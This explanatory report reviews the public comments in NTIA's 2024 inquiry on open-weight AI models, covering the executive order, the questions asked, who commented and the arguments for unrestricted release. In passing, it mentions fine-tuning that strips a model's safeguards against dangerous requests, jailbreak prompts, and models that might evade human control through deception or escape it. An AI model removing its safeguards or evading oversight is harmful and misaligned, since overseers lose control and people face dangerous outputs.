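# Public Comments in the NTIA's 2024 Inquiry on Open-Weight AI Models

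## The 2024 inquiry: what the government asked and why

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public what the government should do about powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. It received 332 comments. NTIA's resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), advised the President to monitor such models but not to restrict them for now.

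### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine its output for any input. Training is expensive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* (2024), a yearly survey of the field, estimates that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million and that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million. Anyone who has the weights can avoid that expense, as NTIA (2024) explained when it announced the inquiry.

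A model is open-weight if its developer puts the weights online for anyone to download, even without the training data and code. Developers of closed models keep the weights and offer access only through a website or programming interface. NTIA named three consequences of making weights available for download.

Other people can alter an open-weight model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. This takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Users can also shrink a model or merge several into one without any new data. Fine-tuning works just as well for removing safeguards, so a user can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests and pass the result on. Closed models have a similar problem, since people "jailbreak" them with cleverly worded prompts and some developers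 sell fine-tuning as a service. But the developer of a closed model can screen what users send and add safety examples to their fine-tuning data. NTIA judged that these defenses do not work reliably once the weights are released.

The developer also loses control and sight of what people do with the model. It cannot cut off a user or moderate use.

Users can also run the model on their own machines or on rented computers. This lets a hospital process patient records without sending them to an AI company, but it gives a fraudster the same privacy. Size somewhat limits this private use, because large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where a legal demand to take a model down can at least be sent to the operator.

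None of this can be undone, because weights are a file. A hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already downloaded and can share. For example, on 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (another word for weights), to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial license. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the whole package was on the message board 4chan as a BitTorrent link. BitTorrent is a protocol that lets users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to switch off. Meta filed takedown requests against copies on other sites, but these could not remove copies on private disks. The French company Mistral AI later deliberately used BitTorrent to release its Mixtral 8x7B model.

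Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that "open release of model weights is irreversible." This creates a timing problem for governments, because restrictions work mainly on models that have not been released, while most research on what models can do uses models that have. NTIA conceded in its report that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the release that the restriction would have prevented.

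There are positions between open and closed, and much of the hope for a compromise rested on them. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which NTIA cited in its request, laid out six levels of access:

- fully closed, like DeepMind's Gopher, which only the developer could study;
- staged release, like OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out in four sizes over nine months;
- hosted access, like the image generator Midjourney, where users type a prompt and get a result;
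- access through a programming interface, like the original GPT-3, which allows more research but still lets the developer track users;
- downloadable, like Meta's OPT-175B;
- fully open, like BLOOM, where the data and documentation are public too.

A developer can also give different users different levels of access, such as letting vetted researchers have the weights while everyone else uses the model through a website. NTIA calls this structured access. It works well while the developer runs the model on its own servers, but poorly once the weights are shared, even with a few selected users. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version as a first stage, and LLaMA's license kept its weights restricted for little more than a week.

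### Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110

The inquiry began with Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains the text. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct. Section 4.6 directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, to consult the public and send the President a report with recommendations within 270 days (by 26 July 2024). The section opens with the premise that publishing weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". The consultation had to cover the risks of people fine-tuning these models or removing their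 safeguards, the benefits to research (including AI safety research), and possible voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage those risks and benefits.

The section applies only to "dual-use foundation models", which section 3(k) of the order defines by five conditions. Such a model

1. learned from broad data;
2. generally uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns by predicting parts of the data and not from labels that people have added;
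3. contains at least tens of billions of parameters;
4. is applicable across a wide range of contexts; and
5. performs at a high level, or would after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, to national economic security, to national public health or safety, or to several of these at once.

The text gives three examples of such dangers. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. A model counts even if its developer supplies it with safeguards against these uses. This matters a good deal for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

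The definition includes a size condition and a danger condition, and neither was easy to apply. In its report, NTIA interpreted the size condition as a threshold of 10 billion parameters, but acknowledged that many capable open-weight models fell below it and that newer small models were matching older large ones. There was no agreed way to show that a given model met the fifth condition, the one about danger. NTIA used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, while noting that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities. In practice, the discussion was therefore about large open-weight models in general, including many that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

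Section 4.2 of the order set a compute threshold that commenters would also argue over. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, companies had to report to the government on any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including who held its weights and how those weights were protected. The requirement left developers free to publish the weights.

### The models of early 2024 and the quarrel over them

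Many open-weight models were already available by then, including Meta's Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral's models, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and the image model Stable Diffusion. Google released Gemma on 21 February, the day NTIA announced its request (Kahn, 2024, *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma*). By Stanford HAI's count, organizations released 149 foundation models in 2023, and 65.7% of them were open, up from 44.4% in 2022.

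Closed models outperformed open-weight models on ten benchmarks by a median of 24.2%. The gap ranged from 4.0% on a test of school mathematics to 317.7% on a test of agentic tasks, which require a model to act through many steps. People worried about dangerous capabilities therefore had to focus mostly on the next generation of open-weight models and how soon it would arrive.

Earlier model releases gave both sides evidence to cite. Kapoor and colleagues recount that OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it feared mass disinformation, but had found no evidence of misuse by the end. After Stable Diffusion's weights came out in August 2022, however, users easily got around the filters against sexual content, and pornographic images spread that resembled real people who had not consented. The later leak of LLaMA prompted a June 2023 letter from two senators, who complained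 that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023).

By the end of that year, some people were arguing that terrorists might use open models to invent viruses and that the most advanced models needed the protection given to nuclear secrets, according to Axios' *Biden team wades into open source AI controversy* (2023). Others answered that public release allows more thorough testing and keeps the technology out of the hands of a few companies. Alan Davidson, who headed NTIA, opened the consultation in Washington on 13 December. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models*, Davidson (2023) recalled a prominent venture capitalist telling him that "You don't open source the Manhattan Project", a statement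 he thought was perhaps extreme. He contrasted it with the worry that a small set of players would control the most important models. He also warned that people were using "open source" loosely, because what they called open-source AI was very different from open-source software, and he wanted the inquiry to bring more precision.

### The request for comment

NTIA published its request in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024 and accepted comments for 30 days, until 27 March. The request contained nine numbered questions with 39 lettered sub-questions, and commenters did not have to answer all of them. Submissions went into a public docket, NTIA-2023-0009.

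In the background section of its request, NTIA described both benefits and risks of open-weight models. It wrote that small businesses, universities and underfunded entrepreneurs had already used them to innovate and advance science. It expected the models to help researchers reproduce one another's work, let outside experts scrutinize AI systems, and promote competition among firms that build on models trained by others. It added that they give individuals and civil society groups tools to resist authoritarian regimes. The risks it listed included harms to security, equity and civil rights, which could come from deliberate misuse, failures of oversight, or a lack of clear accountability. It noted an argument that attackers can use open models to develop attacks on closed ones, because both are trained on similar data. It also observed that fine-tuning needed less and less computing power,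 which gave malicious users more opportunity.

NTIA stated several of the benefits as facts and nearly all the risks as possibilities. Its concrete examples of harm were fake intimate images and mass disinformation. It quoted the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but stopped just before the three example dangers, so the request never mentions weapons of mass destruction. This fits Davidson's comment to Axios in December that he was largely focused on present harms such as bias, security and trust. Commenters who feared catastrophe had to raise the subject themselves, under the broad questions about security.

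The nine questions, in short:

1. What do "open" and "widely available" mean? Could a number of holders settle it, such as 10,000 or a million? How long do open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones?
2. How do the risks compare with those of weights that stay private, and with those of other software and information sources? Which are the most severe, and which the most likely?
3. What are the benefits for competition, research, safety, equity, national security and human rights?
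4. Does it matter whether other components, such as training data, are public as well?
5. Which tests and safeguards work? Can anyone regain control of weights that are already out, at what cost, and how reliably?
6. What can open-source software teach, and how do licenses affect competition and risk?
7. Which voluntary, regulatory or international mechanisms could manage the risks, and who should lead?
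8. How can anyone make plans that will survive changes in the technology? Is the threshold of 10^26 operations a useful measure of risk in the long term?
9. What else should NTIA consider?

The seventh question was the longest, with ten sub-questions. NTIA asked what security, legal or other measures could "reliably prevent wide availability" of a model's weights or limit their end use, and whether the government should support or restrict their publication. It asked whether hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub should carry models that fail safety standards, and who should write those standards. It also asked whether particular people or organizations should have no access to open-weight models, and which foreign governments the United States most needed to work with.

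Late in the comment period, Davidson (2024), in *National Security and Open Weight Models*, told an audience in Washington that NTIA had taken two ideas from its conversations so far. The first was to measure the risks that open weights add to those already posed by closed models and freely available information. The second was that policy could target points along a gradient of openness. Both ideas were already in the request, the first in question 2 and the second in the background section.

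NTIA was seeking advice for a report to the President and proposed no rule. Senior officials acknowledged to reporters that the agency had no specific regulatory authority in this area, according to FedScoop's *Commerce opens comments on regulating certain influential AI models*. They would not comment on which agencies might have a role and admitted that foreign models would be a challenge.

Supporters of open models nonetheless had reason to think the inquiry could lead to restrictions, because the Commerce Department also administers export controls. The notes to the Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) cite an October 2023 report in *The Atlantic* that the department was considering a blockade on a broad category of general-purpose AI programs. They also quote Alan Estevez, the under secretary responsible for export controls, who said of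 large language models in December, "we're having those discussions".

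## Who answered the request

On 5 April 2024, nine days after the deadline, NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments, a figure it repeated in its July report. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, gives a total of 362 in *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Neither organization explains the difference. Late or duplicate submissions are a possible but unconfirmed explanation. The safer number is 332, because NTIA ran the docket and gave that figure twice.

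Some would-be commenters wanted more time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to the short comment period and to NTIA's refusal to extend it. It warned that the agency was "in danger of ignoring issues or data raised in the comment process". Several organizations, including the Chamber, dated their filings 27 March, the day of the deadline, though commenters often wait until the last day even when they have plenty of time.

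### Comments by type of commenter

NTIA did not break down the comments by type of commenter, either when it announced the total or in the overview of its report, so there is no reliable figure for how many came from individuals, companies, trade associations, universities or campaign groups.

The best substitute is the set of comments that NTIA cited in the notes to its report. The set contains 52 separate comments, not counting one joint letter and a response from a federal cybersecurity agency. About half came from companies, investors and trade associations, and most of the rest came from nonprofits, think tanks and groups of academics. NTIA listed only four under the name of a single person: Anthony Barrett, G.S. Hans, Michael Weinberg and Caleb Withers.

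The Open Source Initiative summarized 31 comments, 12 from companies and 19 from what it called nonprofit organizations, including trade associations. NTIA cited 24 of those comments and 28 others, so the two lists cover 59 in total. About 270 comments appear on neither list. Individuals probably wrote many of them, since anyone could comment through a government website, but the lists can't be used to check this.

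Both lists are also selective. NTIA chose comments that helped it make particular points. The Initiative, which favors open models, chose responses it found compelling and left out those from OpenAI and the child protection group Thorn. Percentages calculated from either list would reflect how the comments were chosen more than the makeup of the docket.

### Joint filings

Even a full count of comments would not show how many organizations or people responded. The clearest example is a letter of 25 March defending openness, which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, drafted with the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group in Washington. Many civil society organizations signed this single letter. Mozilla, CDT and the Open Source Initiative signed it and also filed their own comments, so adding the letter's signatories to the list of commenters would count all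 three twice.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for American Progress and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights filed a joint comment. Researchers from Stanford and Princeton also filed a joint comment, which NTIA cited under Rishi Bommasani's name.

Trade associations further complicate the count. SIIA's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) is one comment from the Software & Information Industry Association, which has roughly 375 member companies. It carries more weight than a letter from one programmer, but it should not be counted as 375 comments because individual members may not share the association's position.

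Some filings that carry an organization's name do not necessarily represent its views. Chilson and Whitehair (2024) wrote *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, but stated that the views were their own. Some companies were represented by more than one filing. Microsoft filed a comment, and so did GitHub, the code-hosting site it owns.

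### The main organizations and their requests

Many commenters used the term "marginal risk" for the extra risk that open weights add. NTIA reported general agreement that this was the right thing to measure. Commenters disagreed about how large the risk was and what the government should do before anyone had measured it.

The table gives one request or main point from each of 26 commenters. Where the Open Source Initiative summarized a comment, the entry follows that summary. Most other entries follow passages NTIA quoted, which may be only a small part of a long filing. The entry for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group concerned with AI that is smarter than humans, comes from MIRI's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024).

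| Type | Commenter | Request or main point |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source bodies | Open Source Initiative | Note its work with many parties on a shared definition of open-source AI. |
| | Mozilla | Center the safety debate on marginal risk. |
| | Wikimedia Foundation | Support useful open technologies instead of relying on closed systems to reduce risk. |
| Large developers | Meta | Set common standards for risk assessments, benchmarks and evaluations. |
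| | Google | Assess benefits and risks rigorously. |
| | Microsoft | Work with open-source communities to learn how policies would affect them. |
| | OpenAI | Decide more carefully whether and how to release models as they grow more powerful. |
| Smaller open developers | Stability AI | Make rules that suit small open developers as well as large closed ones. |
| | EleutherAI | Avoid restrictions, which would cost much and achieve little. |
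| | Databricks | Allow open weights even for the most advanced models, and put duties on those who deploy them. |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz | Be wary of general claims about risk, especially from AI companies that want less competition. |
| | Y Combinator | Realize the promise of open-weight models while keeping them in line with shared values. |
| Trade associations | BSA (The Software Alliance) | Avoid restricting open models, and base policy on empirical evidence. |
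| | SIIA | Match policy to the risk and to the degree and type of openness. |
| | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Base decisions on sound science. |
| Academics | Stanford and Princeton researchers | Base policy on marginal risk. |
| | AI Policy and Governance Working Group | Have federal agencies carry out and fund assessments of marginal risk. |
| Security think tanks and research centers | RAND | Coordinate with foreign partners, and consider who abroad could build an equally capable model. |
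| | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Study which kinds of research open weights make possible. |
| | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Prepare export controls for models with dangerous biological abilities, but do not impose them yet. |
| AI safety groups | MIRI | Powerful autonomous AI could escape human control. |
| | The Future Society | Set risk categories and thresholds, and tie safeguards to test results. |
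| | Transformative Futures Institute | Developers can offer structured access, for example through programming interfaces. |
| Civil rights and child protection groups | ACLU and two partners | Open models will increase competition only if they can run at the necessary scale. |
| | Electronic Privacy Information Center | Weigh the advantages, drawbacks and regulatory hurdles at every level of openness. |
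| | Thorn | People already use open models to make sexual abuse images of children. |

Organizations of the same type sometimes disagreed. Among the large developers, Meta argued that wide availability of American open models served the national interest. OpenAI, which kept its leading models closed, told NTIA that it had been able to disrupt state-backed hackers only because they were using models on its servers. Each company's view of the public interest matched how it released its models. Either argument could still be right, but NTIA had reason to look for evidence from parties with less at stake.

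### Events and meetings

NTIA wrote that it based its findings in large part on the written comments and on "extensive stakeholder outreach, including two public events". The overview of its report does not name the events, but they are almost certainly the two at which Davidson spoke.

CDT hosted the first event on 13 December 2023, more than two months before the request for comment came out. According to the transcript, CDT's *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process* (2023), people could attend in person or watch a live stream. The second was on 21 March 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The announcement, CSIS's *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy* (2024), describes a one-hour, live-streamed event with NTIA and the State Department. The discussion took place six days before the deadline, so it could still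 influence what people wrote, though not by much.

NTIA also held listening sessions, starting in December. The Open Source Initiative's *NTIA engages civil society on questions of open foundation models* describes a two-hour session that CDT organized for civil society groups. The Initiative took part, along with other nonprofits.

CDT hosted a public event, organized a listening session, drafted a joint letter and filed its own comment. A count of comments would include CDT once, or twice with the letter, and its own comment would count the same as a paragraph that an individual typed into the government's website. Groups with staff in Washington had more ways to reach NTIA than such a count shows. The overview does not list who attended the meetings or describe how the meetings affected the findings.

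### Who was scarce or missing

Of the 52 comments that NTIA cited, only Thorn's came from a group devoted to protecting children. One is a small number, given that sexual images were among the few harms from open models that had already happened on a large scale. None of the 52 came from a labor union, an association of artists or authors, a state government or a foreign government. The 52 also include no comment from Mistral in France or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, both developers of prominent open models. NTIA referred to the safety policy of Anthropic, a large developer of closed models, but cited no comment from it.

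These parties may still have filed comments. MIRI, the Wikimedia Foundation and Y Combinator all did, and NTIA did not cite them either. NTIA's citations show only whose comments it chose to use, so finding out who did not comment would require a search of the whole docket.

### What the docket can show about public opinion

*Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, an article on the site Hyperdimensional, reviews the comments as a whole and reports that the vast majority of respondents stressed the benefits of open models. A minority wanted to ban or severely restrict them, and almost all the organizations in that minority were AI safety nonprofits.

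The table fits that picture, but dividing commenters into supporters and opponents of restriction loses much of the detail. The Johns Hopkins center opposed imposing export controls immediately but wanted them ready for later. The Future Society asked for thresholds and safeguards but also warned that overly strict policies could leave the market to a few firms. Either could count for or against restriction, depending on how the question is worded.

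A larger difficulty is that commenters selected themselves, and some recruited others. Bloor (2024) posted NTIA's questions to a mailing list for Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain, and hoped that members would answer "in a way that is consistent with the Debian philosophy". The web guide *How to Comment on NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* gave readers instructions for submitting a comment and arguments for open weights, such as economic growth and job creation. NTIA's announcement also reached people worried about AI risk through the Effective Altruism Forum, where that subject comes up often. Such appeals are normal in public comment, but they mean that the balance of the docket depends partly on which communities spread the word better, and open-source software has a very large community used to organizing online.

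Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had filed a comment, later praised the report for drawing on industry, academia and civil society. That fairly describes the comments NTIA cited, but those groups leave out most of the population. Measuring what Americans in general thought about open-weight models would have required surveying a representative sample, including the many people who had never heard of model weights.

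A docket is well suited to collecting arguments. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments on proposed US rules, found that no single group of commenters raised the full set of concerns. It also found that a comment's length, its topic and the agency's bias were important signals of whether the agency would take it up. NTIA was writing a report, not a rule, so the second finding may not apply here, but the first probably does. Someone who read only the companies' comments might have missed Thorn's evidence about abuse images, and someone who read only the safety groups' comments would have learned little about what startups were building.

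## The case for leaving open release unrestricted

Most defenders of open-weight models argued that people were already benefiting from them and that nobody had shown the added danger to be large enough to justify a restriction. They did not claim that the models were harmless.

### The joint letter of 25 March

Mozilla and CDT organized the most prominent statement of this view, the letter *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Twenty-three organizations and 24 academics signed it. The group was politically mixed, ranging from digital rights campaigners such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. When Mozilla (2024) published the letter, CDT's Kevin Bankston said this range showed how many communities cared about open models. Some signatories also had a direct stake. EleutherAI and the Allen Institute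 for AI train open-weight models, and Joelle Pineau, who signed as an academic at McGill University, also led AI research at Meta.

The signatories wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo rather than to NTIA. The first person they copied was Alan Estevez, the official responsible for export controls, which suggests they were worried about export controls as well as NTIA's report.

Supporters of open release argued that open-weight models help small firms and researchers, make it easier to check AI systems for discrimination, and speed up the study of AI risks. They wanted the government to judge the dangers by marginal risk. For disinformation, this would mean asking how much an open-weight model helps someone who already has Photoshop and DALL-E 3, OpenAI's closed image generator. Where openness did add risk, they preferred narrow remedies, such as enforcing civil rights law, to broad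 limits on publishing weights. They thought broad export controls might be impractical and might violate the First Amendment, and said that export controls on encryption in early web browsers had held back international e-commerce.

They asked the government to:

- let the public comment on any export controls it might propose for AI models;
- involve the agencies for competition, civil rights and science in these decisions, as well as those for national security;
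- support more research and development on open approaches to AI;
- work with open-source developers on standards for testing and releasing models;
- find better signs of risk than the computing power used in training.

The signatories conceded that "there are some situations where openness may exacerbate risks from AI." But they held the risks to a higher standard of proof than the benefits, asking for "clear evidence" of the risks while supporting the benefits largely by analogy with open-source software. Someone who worries that nobody can take back published weights might reasonably want the higher standard applied to the benefits instead.

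The filings on this side agree partly because they draw on the same work. On marginal risk, CDT, GitHub, Hugging Face, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the signatories all cited the February 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Staff of CDT, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative co-wrote that paper, so the citations are not independent endorsements.

### Lower entry costs and competition

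The fullest version of the competition argument is in CDT's *NTIA’s Request for Comment regarding Dual-Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). GitHub (2024) added the point about prices. Together they reason as follows:

1. Training a large model takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it, and the market for closed models therefore tends toward concentration.
2. Once a developer publishes weights, other firms can start from the finished model and pay only to adapt and run it.
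3. Their products compete with closed models, which pushes prices down.
4. People can also adapt the model for small markets that the big companies have no reason to serve.

CDT mostly cited evidence of uptake. Meta reported in September 2023 that tens of thousands of startups and entrepreneurs were using Llama 2, and in December that people had downloaded its Llama models over 100 million times. Google's Gemma models passed a million downloads in about a month. These numbers are limited evidence of uptake because Meta was describing its own product and one company can download a model many times.

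The Center for Democracy & Technology reported that large companies such as Dell and Wells Fargo were starting to use open-weight models for internal tasks like coding and finding information. A Dell executive said customers were asking why they should pay for a very large model "that knows very little about my business". Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had also observed open and closed models competing, and thought this allowed a range of firms to invest.

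Most of these commenters based their longer-term case on the history of open-source software, which anyone may use, change and share. GitHub reported that 96% of software contains open-source components. Several filings cited a Harvard Business School study that valued open-source software at $8.8 trillion and estimated that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without it.

Hugging Face (2024) compared the $8.8 trillion with a supply-side value of a little over $4 billion, roughly the cost of writing the software once, and concluded that investment in open technology "pays off over 1000x". The larger figure estimates the cost if every firm that uses the software had to write its own version, which firms would never do, so the ratio isn't a return on investment in the usual sense. GitHub gave another estimate, that investment in open-source development contributes about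 $38 billion to US GDP. The two figures measure different things, and neither measures anything about AI.

The analogy between open weights and open-source software is also loose. GitHub itself compared weights to "a compiled software library", which is code that computers can run but people can't easily read. The volunteers who improve Linux edit readable source code, and nobody can edit a model's billions of numbers that way. Fine-tuning partly makes up for this by letting people change a model without understanding how it works inside. CDT cautioned that "the past of open source is not a promise" of the same effects in AI.

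Hugging Face also argued that high costs and trade secrets would not protect the leading companies for long. It wrote that an open alternative had followed every recent prominent closed model, as Meta's OPT and the BLOOM project had followed GPT-3, and that Databricks, a data and AI company, had reportedly trained a competitive model for $10 million. Open models still trailed closed ones in March 2024, with a median gap of 24.2% as measured by Stanford HAI. But if Hugging Face was right that open models would keep catching up, a restriction on American releases would delay wide access more than prevent it.

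### Safety research and independent audit

Hugging Face gave the most detailed account of why outside researchers need weights. When someone studies a closed model through a programming interface, the company may rewrite the prompt, filter the output or switch to a newer version of the model. If the model's score on a test for bias changes over six months, the researcher may not know whether the model changed or the filters did. Weights on the researcher's own computer stay the same, so other people can repeat the test.

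Researchers cannot perform some tests just by sending a model prompts and reading its answers. To measure how much energy a model uses, they have to run it on known hardware. Checking whether the test questions were in a model's training data can require access to its internal calculations or to the probabilities it assigns to words, which companies do not consistently provide. Running models locally also makes new tests cheaper to develop, because developing one takes many trial runs. Hugging Face developed its tests of bias in image generators on models it could run locally, then applied them to commercial systems.

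Memorization, when a model repeats its training text word for word, matters for privacy and copyright, and research on it is a good argument for open release. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, told NTIA that open models let people examine training data for signs that a model is unsafe for a particular use. EleutherAI's own releases had already made such work possible. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022), which Hugging Face cited, studied EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models and the Pile, the public dataset used to train them. Carlini and colleagues gave a model the start of a passage from the Pile and checked whether it continued with the exact original words. Larger models did so more often, and all the models did so more often for passages that occur many times in the data.

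The researchers needed the dataset to know which passages to try, and several models of different sizes trained on the same text to separate the effect of size from that of the data. The experiment is therefore an argument for publishing data at least as much as weights. Meta did not publish the training data for Llama 2, so nobody outside the company could run the same experiment on it.

The ACLU and partners including the National Fair Housing Alliance made a similar point about civil rights in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). One of their examples was PATTERN, a tool that the federal Bureau of Prisons uses to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Its developers used data on rearrest or return to custody, which the groups thought reflected biased policing more than actual crime. Another was a Pennsylvania county's system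 for deciding which families to investigate. It drew on child welfare, probation and behavioral health records, which hold more data on people who have had more contact with government. Auditors found these problems because they had information about the data and design. Neither tool is a large foundation model, and weights alone would have revealed little about either problem.

Open-weight models can also help protect closed ones. Hugging Face noted that researchers had used LLaMA 2 to develop a method for "stealing" the last layer of a closed model, and companies could then defend against that method. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, argued that developers must stay free to release weights because safety benchmarks depend on them. Its support is more credible than most because its safety working group includes organizations that keep their weights private as well as ones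 that publish them.

These arguments show that independent researchers need access, but not that everyone does. Hugging Face itself distinguished the breadth of access from its scale, and suggested that an independent organization could grant access to weights for particular research projects. It also described secure environments where researchers can work on a complete model without taking a copy away, though these require a lot of computing power and staff. Its best argument for going further was that auditors should not depend on the developer's permission. If a government could guarantee that independence by other means, much of the research argument for unrestricted release would no longer apply.

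### Privacy through local use

A company that runs a closed model may store the text users send, train on it or lose control of it. Running an open-weight model locally avoids these risks. EleutherAI thought this mattered most in medicine, government benefits and personal finance. GitHub added that government agencies could fine-tune a model on records they are not allowed to share with outsiders.

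Hugging Face supported the point with two incidents from 2023. A fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned the service over its handling of personal data.

How much privacy people gain depends on the hardware they can afford. Hugging Face wrote that developers had adapted open-weight models to run on single graphics processors and on ordinary computer processors. But the ACLU and its partners quoted a journalist's warning that Grok, a very large model whose weights Elon Musk's company xAI had just released, was useless to anyone without "a six-figure AI inference rig". Most users of a model that size would have to rent machines from a cloud company, which would again involve a third party, even if users had more control over what it stored. A restriction on only the very largest models would therefore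 reduce privacy less than these filings suggest.

The people whose data went into the model also have privacy interests. Hugging Face acknowledged that models can reproduce personal information from their training data and that public weights can make attacks slightly easier, though it thought such attacks were rarely the most efficient method. It recommended removing personal data before training. That is the right time, because a developer can't correct copies that others have downloaded.

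### Less dependence on a few suppliers

Companies that build products on other firms' models complained to CDT in interviews that closed providers often changed their programming interfaces, model versions and terms of service, which made it hard to keep a product stable or honor a contract with a client. A firm with its own copy of the weights can keep using the same version for as long as it likes. GitHub pointed out that the firm can also choose a model and then decide separately who runs it.

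Hugging Face was more concerned about data. It expected training costs to fall and large companies to monopolize good data next. Firms that use closed services hand over some of their data. If they run open-weight models themselves, they can keep it or pool it with partners on their own terms.

CDT also warned of "algorithmic monoculture". If most large employers screen applicants with the same model, and it wrongly rates someone as unsuitable, they could all reject that person. A few companies could also end up deciding what knowledge and opinions an AI system may express, which CDT thought should worry people on the left and the right.

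Open weights only partly remedy monoculture. If thousands of firms build on the same Llama model, they may all inherit the same flaw. Fine-tuning adds some variety, and firms can compare several open-weight models before choosing one, but CDT's download figures suggest how popular a single model family can become.

Some commenters cited benefits outside the United States. According to the Open Source Initiative, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thought open models could help places that have historically had less access to knowledge. GitHub argued that censors would find it harder to suppress a model that people can share as a file than to block a website.

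### Supporters with commercial or deregulatory reasons

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz suspected that some AI companies were exaggerating the risks of open models to protect themselves from competitors. Mozilla was blunter and saw "a clear agenda to stifle competition and limit oversight" behind the closed companies' talk of misuse.

The accusers also had commercial interests. Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in Mistral. Stability AI had built its business around Stable Diffusion, and Hugging Face and GitHub host other people's models. Databricks released its own open-weight model, DBRX, on 27 March, the day the comment period closed.

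Databricks went furthest of the companies in the Open Source Initiative's summary. It wanted the government to allow open weights "even at the frontier level", meaning for the most capable models. It would have regulated consumer products and high-risk uses instead, and placed the duties on whoever deploys the model. This is reasonable because a deployer such as a hospital knows how it will use a model, and the original developer may not. But the approach would also leave companies that publish weights, such as Databricks, with few obligations, and it offers little protection against a criminal who runs the model privately and doesn't intend to comply.

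Stability AI emphasized grassroots innovation, while IBM emphasized national competitiveness along with safety and transparency. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued on behalf of small businesses, citing its own finding that 71% of them planned to adopt the latest technology, including AI. That figure isn't specific to open-weight models, since a business using a closed chatbot would also count. The Chamber also accepted that developers can have valid reasons not to release weights, so it was defending their freedom to choose more than open release.

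Castro (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the case for deregulation in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*. His main precedent was encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann published Pretty Good Privacy, a free program that encrypted messages much more strongly than US export rules allowed. The government investigated him and later dropped the case. Castro argued that the export rules failed to keep encryption from criminals and hurt American users and companies that wanted secure products.

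Encryption is a good precedent for how hard it is to contain software, but a weaker one for how much harm software can do, because encryption mainly protects information, while officials feared that some future AI models could help people build weapons. Castro answered that governments should target the harm itself. When bank robbers began to use cars, he wrote, the government gave law enforcement new resources instead of banning cars.

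Castro also predicted that if the United States restricted its own developers, China and other countries would fill the gap, and the US government would lose influence over the technology. NTIA advised against restrictions in 2024, yet by the end of 2025 the best open-weight models were Chinese. This supports his point that foreign developers could take the lead, but it also suggests that leaving American developers unrestricted was not enough to keep them ahead.

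Chilson and Whitehair's comment for the Abundance Institute (2024) questioned the whole exercise. They thought NTIA was trying to divide a continuous range of models into categories so that the government could assign a different level of risk to each.

### Disagreements over what "open" means and where to stop

The Open Source Initiative cared most about definitions. Its comment, *OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024), contained a draft standard under which anyone may use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose. The draft also required access to whatever people would prefer to work from when modifying the system. For ordinary software, this means the source code. The Initiative was still consulting on whether, for AI, it meant the weights, the training data or both.

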